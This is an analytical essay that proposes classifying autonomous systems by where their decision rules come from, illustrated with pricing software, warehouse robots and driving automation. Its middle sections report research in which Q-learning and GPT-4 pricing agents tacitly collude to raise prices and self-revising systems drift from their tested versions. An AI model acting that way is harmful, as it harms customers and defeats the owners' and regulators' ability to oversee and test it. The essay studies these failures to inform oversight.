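# Classifying AI Risk by Where a System's Decision Rules Come From

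## Two ways to classify a system that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person directing each step. Cruise control, missile-defence guns, software that sets prices and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer are all autonomous to some degree. People who build, buy or regulate such systems classify them mostly to decide how much checking a system needs before release and how much monitoring afterwards. They usually classify them by human position, which is whether a person approves each action, supervises with the power to intervene, or is absent while the system operates.

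Another way is to classify a system by where its behaviour came from, which we can call its rule origin. Programmers may have written its rules. A training process may have found them by searching for whatever scored best on an objective that people set. Or the system may have worked them out itself after its owners put it to use. Two machines with the same supervisor, screen and stop button can have completely different rule origins. The three-part scheme based on rule origin has no recognised author, though parts of it appear in several published frameworks, and its usefulness is an open question.

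Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* that a classification of AI systems is good or bad only relative to some purpose. It should be fit for that purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. In a classification of risk, a system's class should tell people what kind of failure to expect and what kind of oversight would catch it.

### Where the person stands

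The best-known scale of human position comes from underwater robotics. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how the operator and the computer divide this work and sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does everything except the execution, which is left to the computer. At level 2, the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It always reports what it did at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides the person should know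 at level 9. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The lower levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale shift the work of finding an action to the computer, the middle levels shift the final decision, and most of the upper levels concern what the person learns afterwards. No level specifies how the computer chooses. This omission mattered little in 1978 because the control software they surveyed consisted of languages and algorithms for driving manipulators, and in practice people wrote the rules at every level.

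A single number is a coarse measure of automation, because a machine can do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each. In Israel's Iron Dome, as *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) described it, radar finds the incoming rocket, the computer recommends a response, an operator must decide almost at once whether to fire, and the launcher carries out the decision. Three functions are heavily automated, while selecting the action requires a person. The 2000 paper also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it, so automating the analysis changes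 the operator's job too.

Policy debates mostly use a simpler vocabulary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it back at least to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with and without "a human in the loop". Later writers added a middle term. In Human Rights Watch's definitions, an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. These three categories correspond roughly to level 5, level 6 and the levels above. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it has a nominal supervisor whose supervision is too limited to matter.

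Endsley and Kaber tested this tradition experimentally in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), varying the level of automation within one dynamic control task. The study's premise was that intermediate levels keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation and cope better than operators who are out of the loop. Researchers dispute how far such findings generalize. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real-life observation is frustrating. They want studies of the problems that designers of real plants face. The older scheme's predictions are contested too, so rule origin does not have to compete with a settled theory.

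DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to stop classifying systems by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. One of his objections is that the answer depends on how one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set speed and slows it for obstacles. The driver is in the loop if the relevant process includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Officials disagree in the same way about unmanned aircraft that take their orders from a crewed one. Someone might place the pilot who directs them on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

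He also objects that the loop leaves out what people did before the system began operating. For example, the C-RAM is a land-based American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and its operator has about half a second to override it. Peter W. Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, observed that the human does take part in the decision, but "mainly in the initial programming of the robot". Most of the human judgement in that system went into its rules rather than the operator's supervision.

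### Three ways to arrive at a rule

A decision rule is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. We can write it as a function π, where a = π(o) is the action the system takes after observation o. The rule may be stored in code, in the weights of a neural network, or in a text file that the system reads before it acts. Rule origin refers to how the system came to use this function rather than another.

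With written rules, a person specifies π. For example, someone decided that the gun should fire at objects above a certain speed on a certain path, and programmed that rule.

With learned rules, nobody states π. Developers pick a large family of functions, π_θ, where θ stands for a long list of adjustable numbers, and they fix an objective J that gives every member of the family a score. Training then searches for the setting with the highest score:

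θ* = argmax J(θ)

The search usually stops at a good setting without proof that it is the best. The developers then freeze the result, and the system runs the same function until the next release. People chose the objective, the family of functions and usually the data, but they did not choose what the function does with any particular observation and may not know until they try it.

With self-generated rules, the function carries a date. At time t the system acts by its current rule, aₜ = πₜ(oₜ), and collects an experience eₜ: what it saw, what it did, how things turned out. An update procedure U then yields the next rule:

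πₜ₊₁ = U(πₜ, eₜ)

The rule that runs after a thousand such steps depends on a thousand experiences that no tester had seen on the day of release.

Other authors have drawn parts of this distinction. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, finds three views of autonomy in the literature: an engineering view, on which a system decides and operates without human involvement; a computational view, on which it learns and adapts; and a defence view, on which it carries out a pre-planned mission and reacts to uncertainty in its surroundings without external control. A frozen network that flies a drone unattended is highly autonomous on the engineering view but, once in the air, not at all autonomous on the computational view. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *INSYTE* that few single-ladder scales consider whether a system runs on encoded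 rules or on machine learning.

A sceptic can argue that the self-generated class is empty. If U and the starting rule are both fixed, the system is one unchanging function of everything it has ever observed and done, and only the input grows. I think the sceptic is right about the mathematics. This is also DiNapoli's complaint about the loop in another form, because whether the rule changed depends on where one draws the line between the rule and the system's memory. A reasonable convention is to count whatever the system takes in for the task at hand as observation, and whatever outlasts the task and shapes later ones as part of the rule. A temperature reading is then an observation, while a note that an AI agent saves on Monday and follows on Thursday is part of its rule. The convention will be harder to apply to systems whose single task lasts for months.

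Somebody also wrote or trained the update procedure U, so no system is entirely self-made. Calling a system's rules self-generated means that people chose the update procedure but not the rules it produced.

A more common difficulty is that some designs mix written and learned rules. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) proposes that machines run on action plans, which are if-then rules whose "if" part gives the reason for acting. One example is a plan for a self-driving ambulance: if a neural network with a certain architecture and training indicates that the patient should travel with siren and lights, then use siren and lights. This rule is written, but the person who wrote it did not decide which patients get the siren, and a reviewer could not find that out by reading it. It seems best to classify such a system by whichever part determines the action in the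 case under discussion, so one vehicle can have a written rule for braking and a learned one for recognising what is in front of it.

### Who chose the rule, and when

The three classes combine two distinctions into what looks like a single scale. One is who or what selected the rule, and the other is whether the selection happened before or during use. Separating them gives six combinations, and the scheme has names for only some of them.

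| What selected the rule | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by stating it | Written rules | An operator edits the rules of a running system |
| Optimisation of an objective that people fixed | Learned rules, then frozen | Learning in use from a fixed objective: the border case |
| The system, by a standard it formed or revised itself | A system drafts its own rules in development, and its makers release them unchanged | Self-generated rules in the strictest sense |

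The border case between learned and self-generated rules causes the most trouble because it is common. For example, a program that adjusts its behaviour every hour to raise a number its owner chose fits both definitions. Its rules count as learned because people fixed the objective in advance, and as self-generated because the system revises them while in use and acts on the revisions.

One option is to classify by timing alone, so that any system that changes in use goes into the self-generated class. There is a decent argument for this, since someone who tested the system on Friday wants to know whether it is still the same system on Monday, and that depends on timing, whoever set the objective. But if the objective is fixed, an overseer can use it to predict the direction in which the rules will move, and a single label discards that valuable information. For actual cases, it is safer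 to record both what selected the rules and when, and to find out which of the two was predictive.

### Rules and goals

Whether a system makes its own rules is a separate question from whether it has its own purposes. Mökander and his co-authors distinguish the two when they list what bears on a system's potential for harm. Model stability is the extent to which a system may alter its own control structure, and goal freedom concerns whether its goals are known and stable. A program can rewrite its rules every night while pursuing a fixed goal. The opposite combination also exists in a mild form, since a planner written entirely by people can still set itself intermediate goals that no one listed.

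A system can do damage without having goals of its own. Hooker and Kim imagine a robot caregiver that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. The owner supplied the goal, and the robot found the means. Classifying a system by rule origin covers only where the means came from, so a high-risk system may also need to be classified by where its goals came from.

An older meaning of autonomy, giving oneself a law, is closer to rule origin than to human position. Hooker and Kim object that AI research has reduced this to independence from control. On their Kantian account, an agent acts autonomously only if coherent reasons can explain what it does. They take ethical principles to be conditions of that coherence, so an autonomous act cannot be unethical. In their view, a pupil who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 because it is his own free choice has misunderstood autonomy. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*,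 uses a weaker notion, control over oneself, and borrows three measures of it from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour, how far the agent generated those mechanisms itself, and how far it can reflect on them and modify them. These measures resemble the progression from written to learned to self-generated rules, except that Boden counts any learning as part of the agent's own history, whereas rule origin separates training before release from learning in use. Wheeler thinks that a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of evidence.

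### One warehouse, three robots

An invented case shows what each classification captures. In a warehouse, wheeled robots carry crates from shelves to packing tables, crossing an aisle where people walk. At the crossing, a robot can stop, slow to a crawl, or continue at 1.5 metres per second. One supervisor watches twelve robots on a screen and can halt any of them with a button. She approves nothing in advance, so she is on the loop, at about level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. This supervision stays the same throughout the example.

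In the written version, an engineer has specified that the robot stops if its scanner detects anything within two metres, creeps if the nearest object is between two and five metres away, and otherwise keeps its speed. The scanner sweeps the floor at shin height, so it misses the raised forks of a forklift standing beside the aisle, which hang over the crossing with nothing beneath them. The robot drives its load into the forks. It followed its rule exactly, and every robot with the same code would have done the same. A colleague could have found the gap without running the robot, by checking the rule against a list of the warehouse's equipment.

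In the learned version, developers trained a network in a simulator, giving it one point for each crate delivered and taking away a hundred for each collision, and then froze it. The simulated pedestrians always halted at a painted line beside the aisle, so the network learned not to slow down for a person close to the line. Real pickers, with their arms full, walk straight over it. Developers could not have found this problem by reading the network, which consists of several million unlabeled numbers, but an afternoon of trials with pedestrians who do not stop would have shown it. This failure is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

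The self-generated version starts out with the engineer's written rule, thresholds and all, and adjusts it after every shift to deliver more crates. For three weeks it meets nobody at the crossing between two and four in the afternoon, and it shrinks the creeping zone for those hours from five metres to two. Then the company adds an afternoon shift. The acceptance test on the day of release was honest and thorough, and the rule that passed it no longer exists. A log entry reading "five metres to two, afternoons only" would have alerted anyone whose job was to read it, and so would a requirement that somebody approve the change. Permission to alter a rule, as distinct from permission to carry it out, is called revision authority. Here the robot had it and the supervisor did not. (The owner fixed the objective, more crates, so this robot belongs in the border cell of the table.)

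In all three accidents, the supervisor saw a robot move normally until it hit something. At full speed a robot covers two metres in about 1.3 seconds, and she has eleven others to watch. Classifying the system by human position would have correctly predicted that she could not intervene in time in any of the three cases. It also suggests requiring her approval for each crossing, which might prevent all three accidents but would make the warehouse very slow. However, this classification gives no reason to expect three different accidents, and it doesn't help someone with a week before opening day decide whether to spend it reading code, running trials or setting up a change log.

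### The hypothesis, and a fair test of it

The hypothesis is that each class has a typical failure and a matching form of oversight. Written rules fail when the people who wrote them did not foresee a situation or described it wrongly, and reviewing the rules before use catches this. Learned rules fail when they fit the objective or the training conditions instead of what people wanted, so oversight means scrutinizing the objective and testing the system under conditions that differ from training. Self-generated rules fail when they move away from the version that people tested, so oversight means controlling changes, recording each one, and being able to reverse it.

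The warehouse example is not evidence for any of this, because whoever invents an example can choose accidents that fit the argument. Evidence has to come from comparisons that vary one classification while holding the other constant. The first comparison would vary where the rules come from while keeping the job, the supervisor and the supervisor's powers the same. If both the kind of failure and the kind of check that would have caught it change, then rule origin carries information that human position lacks. The second comparison would keep the rules the same and move the person from approving to supervising to absent. If failures change only when the person's position changes, classifying systems by rule origin adds nothing useful.

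The two could also interact. A person who approves every action might well catch a gap in a written rule, because the resulting action would look wrong. She would be less likely to notice slow drift, because each action would look much like the previous day's.

A laboratory could already run half of this design. The 1999 study of automation levels varied human position within a single task. A similar experiment on rule origin would give operators the same task and console but three controllers, each with rules from a different origin. The controllers would need about the same average score beforehand, so that differences in the results wouldn't simply reflect how good each controller was.

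The main difficulty in comparing real systems is that designers do not choose at random where a system's rules come from. They write the rules themselves when they can specify what they want, and use training when they cannot, as with telling a pedestrian from a shadow. Learned systems therefore end up with harder jobs in less orderly places, so if they fail more often or more strangely, the cause may be the job rather than the origin of their rules. The most useful comparisons are between systems that do the same work but whose rules have different origins.

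The hypothesis also risks circular reasoning. Self-generated rules can, by definition, drift away from the tested version, because a rule that could not change after release would not be in the class. The hypothesis must also claim that the drift causes the harm, and that a check on changes would have caught it when a supervisor or a pre-release test did not. Learned rules carry a similar risk, since almost any bad outcome can be explained afterwards as a flaw in the objective. Analysts can guard against this by assigning the class from the design documents and writing down the expected failure before they open the accident report.

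## Pricing software: one job done with rules of three origins

Shops, hotels and petrol stations let software set many of their prices, often without anyone approving a new price before customers see it. In all three kinds of pricing software compared here, the owner sets up the program and may check it later. The hypothesis about rule origin predicts a different problem in each: a gap in the written formula, a flawed objective in the software that learns its prices, and drift in the program that revises its own plans. The owner's role alone would suggest the same problem in all three, an error that continues until someone notices.

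### Two formulas and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen explains how he worked out the cause by reloading the page day after day.

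Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made it the cheapest by a hair. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is growth of about 27% a day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook followed, at $134.97. Starting from $134.97, a price growing at that rate needs about 51 days to reach the peak, so the sellers may have left their software alone for seven weeks.

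Neither formula is foolish by itself. Undercutting a rival slightly is common retail practice. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither seller seems to have foreseen a rival whose price was calculated from its own. This is how one would expect written rules to fail. Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, took it as normal for the trade: "Welcome to the world of algorithmic book pricing".

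A colleague who read one of the formulas before use could not have predicted the spiral, because it depended on the product of the two multipliers and each seller knew only one. But the colleague could have noticed that the formula tied the price only to a rival's price, and not to anything else, such as the cost of the book. Eisen calls the missing part a "sanity check", and an upper limit on the price would have been enough. Monitoring would also have worked, since an alert set at $1,000 would have gone off on about the ninth day. The sellers had good reason to want such an alert, because a book priced in the millions is unlikely to sell.

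### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the same job to programs that start without any pricing formula. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Both firms set prices at the same time, customers buy one of the products or neither, and then the firms see each other's prices and choose again. If the firms met only once, each would do best by charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. Each firm earns more if both stay near 1.92, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other.

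The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Here the situation s is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates all the future profit that will follow from charging price a in situation s, counting later profit for less. After each period the program corrects the entry it has just used:

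Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the prices a′ available there. In the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight on the future δ was 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 5.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the best entry for the new situation is 5.10. The bracket comes to 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.10 = 5.145, and the entry moves 15% of the way towards it, to about 5.02. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry. It also tries prices at random, constantly at first and then less and less, because it cannot value a price it has never charged.

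The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. Over a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

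To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other, the researchers took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In the most common case, where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Most pairs were back at the old price after five to seven periods. The price war made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Economists regard this pattern of punishment and return to high prices as the mark of collusion, because it gives each seller a selfish reason to keep its price high. The controls also support this interpretation. Programs without a memory, which cannot punish a price cut, made only small profit gains. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to later profit,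 the gain fell to 16%.

Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. An examiner reading the source code would have found a lawful instruction to maximise profit. The trained table is more informative, since it shows what the program will do in each of the 225 situations, but the examiner has to think to check how it responds to a price cut. Watching prices helps less than it did with the fly book, because a steady price of 1.78 looks ordinary to anyone who does not know the competitive price. The owner sees only good profits.

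When the researchers paired each trained program with one it hadn't trained against, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had developed its own way of coordinating. As the programs kept updating their tables, they regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. An owner who tests such a program against a stand-in rival could therefore see fairly competitive prices, approve it, and later find it charging far more.

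That sequence is drift from the tested version, the failure expected of self-generated rules. But a person fixed the objective, so Q-learning that continues during use belongs in the border cell between learned and self-generated rules. If an owner froze the table after training, its rules would simply be learned. If both firms had frozen their tables, programs that had not trained together could not have re-established cooperation. For this failure, knowing when the rules changed was more useful than knowing who chose the objective.

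### Sellers that leave themselves notes

Critics doubted that Q-learning would cause much trouble in real markets. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and his co-authors tried, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Competitors may also be able to exploit a program while it is still learning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid the long learning period. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) observes, they come trained on broad data and take instructions in ordinary language, so a firm can use one without training it for its own market.

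Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and his co-authors had used. Each run had two sellers and lasted 300 periods. Every period, each seller's model received a prompt with its instructions, the unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices, and its own sales and profits. The prompt also contained two files, one of plans and one of insights, which the model had written the period before. The model explained its reasoning, rewrote both files and set a price. Since a language model keeps no memory between calls, only these files carried its reasoning from one period to the next.

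Such a seller has rules of all three origins. People wrote the instructions, training fixed the model's weights, and the model wrote the plans that guided its next price. The prompt also included an amount above which no customer would buy, a ceiling that the booksellers' formulas lacked. The ceiling gave no protection here, because it was more than one and a half times the monopoly price, and the sellers could make large profits at prices well below it.

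The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher under the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The average price under the second was 1.69, and each firm earned about 28.6 a period. Competition would have given 22.3 and monopoly 33.8, so the firms gained roughly 55% of the difference.

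A prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording. When asked directly whether lower prices sell more, GPT-4 answered yes in all 20 trials under each version of the prompt, whether or not the prompt mentioned it. In a later experiment, Fish and colleagues told the model that early profit is better than late profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, since an impatient firm has less to fear from a future price war. But the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. A prompt reviewer can therefore rule out an explicit instruction to collude but cannot tell which of two innocent prompts will cost customers more.

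Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt, and found an average price of 1.79. The profit gain was about 43% on average and 60% at the median, clearly lower than GPT-4's under the same prompt. Their 2025 follow-up study found the tendency, in varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested models in a market where firms decide how much of several goods to produce rather than what to charge. The models divided the market between them, an arrangement that someone looking only for matching prices could easily miss.

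### Whether the notes are to blame

The Q-learners and the language models both set prices in the same simulated market with the owner absent, and both ended up with high prices. If these are different failures, they must differ in what caused the high prices. The language models fit the self-generated class only if their notes pushed prices up, in which case a check on changes to the notes should have caught it.

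There is some evidence that the content of the notes influences the seller's prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, erased the seller's insights and replaced its plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting the rival, the price was 0.038 lower. Part of the effect may come from erasing the insights, and the effect is modest, at less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

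Other findings suggest that much of the tendency was there before the model wrote anything down. The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 under the second prompt but by only 0.020 under the first, which the researchers take as a sign that the first prompt already disposed the model to avoid price wars. Pairs with different instructions also kept prices above the competitive level, whereas the mismatched Q-learners stopped cooperating until they had relearned how. This is consistent with a disposition that both sellers acquired in training.

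The researchers tested the effect of erasing the model's notes between periods, but only for a seller without competitors. The model found the best price in 12 of 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them. Nobody has reported the same test with two sellers. That test would settle much of the question of what keeps prices high. If prices fell to the competitive level once the notes were gone, the self-written plans would be the cause. If prices stayed high, this would be a failure of learned rules, with the prompt as an added factor.

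For now, the second reading seems more likely. On that reading, the two laboratory failures are of the same kind, because both systems pursue the profit they were told to pursue at the expense of customers whom the objective leaves out. But different checks would find them. Simulating 300 periods against another language model is enough to expose the problem in the language models before release, whereas a mismatched Q-learner can look harmless at first. The scheme would recommend reading the notes, but that is a weak check here. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences of plans mentioned a price war, about six in each run. Most of the rest were ordinary business plans, such as keeping the price within a range that had been profitable.

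Asking the model provides even weaker evidence. When Fish and her co-authors asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

### Petrol stations

Laboratory markets are simple, and real firms do not publish their pricing code. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they treated a station as an adopter if it showed an abrupt change in signs of automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. Stations also choose whether to adopt, and may do so because their margins are already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by the station's brand headquarters to isolate the part of the decision that did not come from local conditions.

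Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. Better demand forecasting alone should have raised margins at stations without local competition too. In markets of two or three stations where all the competitors had adopted, the rise was 30%, according to MSI's (2024) summary of a talk by Daniel Ershov, one of the study's four authors. This looks like softer competition, and it is the best evidence that something similar to the laboratory effect happens in real markets.

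The study does not show where the pricing rules came from. In their account of it, Clark and Ershov describe pricing software in general as having moved from rule-based to AI-driven, but the data contain prices and margins, not programs. A programmer could write a rule that matches every price cut immediately and returns to the old price a few days later, and rivals would soon learn that cutting prices is pointless. A fuel station using that rule might show the same prices as one whose software had learned to do this. Regulators can therefore detect the harm by monitoring prices, but to know which kind of software to restrict, they have to examine the software itself.

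### What competition law looks for

American competition law has long relied on banning secret deals between competitors, so regulators look for explicit collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains why this approach fails for learning algorithms, which can raise prices without any deal. The main federal statute, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. The Q-learners and the language models did not make one in any ordinary sense, and their owners never spoke to each other.

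The cases that have made progress in court involve competitors who share a supplier. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, reports that the court found three allegations sufficient together: the hotels gave current private price and occupancy data to one platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The ruling decides only that the suit may go ahead. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that the hotels formally kept the final say over prices but allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations. On a scale of human position this counts as a person in the loop, but the court still let the claim proceed.

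In a similar dispute over petrol, Californian drivers proposed a class action in June 2026 against station operators including Walmart, BP and Marathon Petroleum. The drivers allege that the operators used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026).

Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, has advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether private information from competitors comes back in the recommendations. This advice is sensible for the hotels, but a shop that ran either of the laboratory systems could follow all of it and still charge close to the monopoly price, because the only information those programs received about competitors was their public prices. Glad has also warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance",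 which makes the firm responsible but doesn't specify what it should have checked.

Calvano and colleagues propose that agencies and courts subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which no one can do with human managers. Their rematching experiment suggests that one firm's program could at first look fairly competitive if it were tested against a stand-in for its rival. An agency would therefore need both competitors' programs, in the state they had reached on the market. When the seller is a language model, that state includes the prompt and notes as well as the model.

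## Driving automation: the same level with different rules

The best-known autonomy scale for machines is J3016, the standard for cars that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued in 2014. Carmakers and regulators now use its six levels, from 0 to 5. A car's level depends on how the person and the system share the driving, so two cars can have the same level even if programmers wrote one car's driving rules and training produced the other's. Tesla's driver-assistance software moved from largely written to largely learned rules without changing level, which makes it close to a real test of whether it matters where the rules come from.

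### What the levels measure

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines its levels using three terms. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping it.

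| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must take over when asked | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

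Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, and a taxi that drives itself around one city with nobody at the wheel is Level 4. The level depends on who does each part of the driving, who takes over, and under what conditions the system works, not on how the system chooses when to brake.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, changes lanes, turns at junctions and handles traffic lights, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it throughout, which makes it Level 2. To support this classification, Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European regulators, quotes the standard's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature", whatever the technology can do. The same filing asks for exemptions from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, partly because FSD's neural network learned to drive by imitating people. Tesla calls this approach "incompatible with traditional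 rules-based, deterministic regulations". By Tesla's account, then, the origin of a system's rules doesn't affect its level but strongly affects which safety regulations the car can meet.

The standard has not changed on this point. SAE published the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization in 2021. According to SAE International (2021), the main changes clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. The standard seems not to have been revised since. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still took definitions from the April 2021 edition in its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

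### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. A car's automation level reflects its maker's intention, so a test car meant to run eventually without a driver counts as Level 4 even while someone supervises it. In this case, the level did not even describe the operator's role.

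The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Label the system gave Herzberg | Movement it predicted |
|---|---|---|
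| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Developers normally use trained networks to label objects, and such a network can easily mislabel a person walking beside a bicycle at night. But the wrong labels did so much damage because of how the rest of the software handled them, and programmers appear to have written that part.

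Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Several seconds of those positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The software also predicted movement partly from the goals it assigned to each type of object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it might not have predicted that she would move into the car's lane even if it had labeled her correctly.

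Another written rule governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had it hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard. During that second, the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The car was travelling at just over 40 miles an hour and covered about 18 metres during the delay. The system was then to brake hard only if doing so could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

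Full braking at 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late to avoid hitting Herzberg, though it would have reduced the impact speed. The earlier rules caused a longer delay. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

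Classifying the system by rule origin would have suggested two checks. Testing with people crossing in unusual ways could have exposed the unstable labels, and a reviewer who read the prediction rules could have asked how the car would respond to someone crossing between junctions. Either check alone might have been enough to prevent the crash, because it needed both faults. This combination of faults is awkward for a scheme that gives each system one class. Testers who examined only the labelling might have accepted an occasional switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle", and a reviewer who assumed the labels were steady might have seen little harm in discarding an object's history when its label changed.

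### When supervisors stop watching

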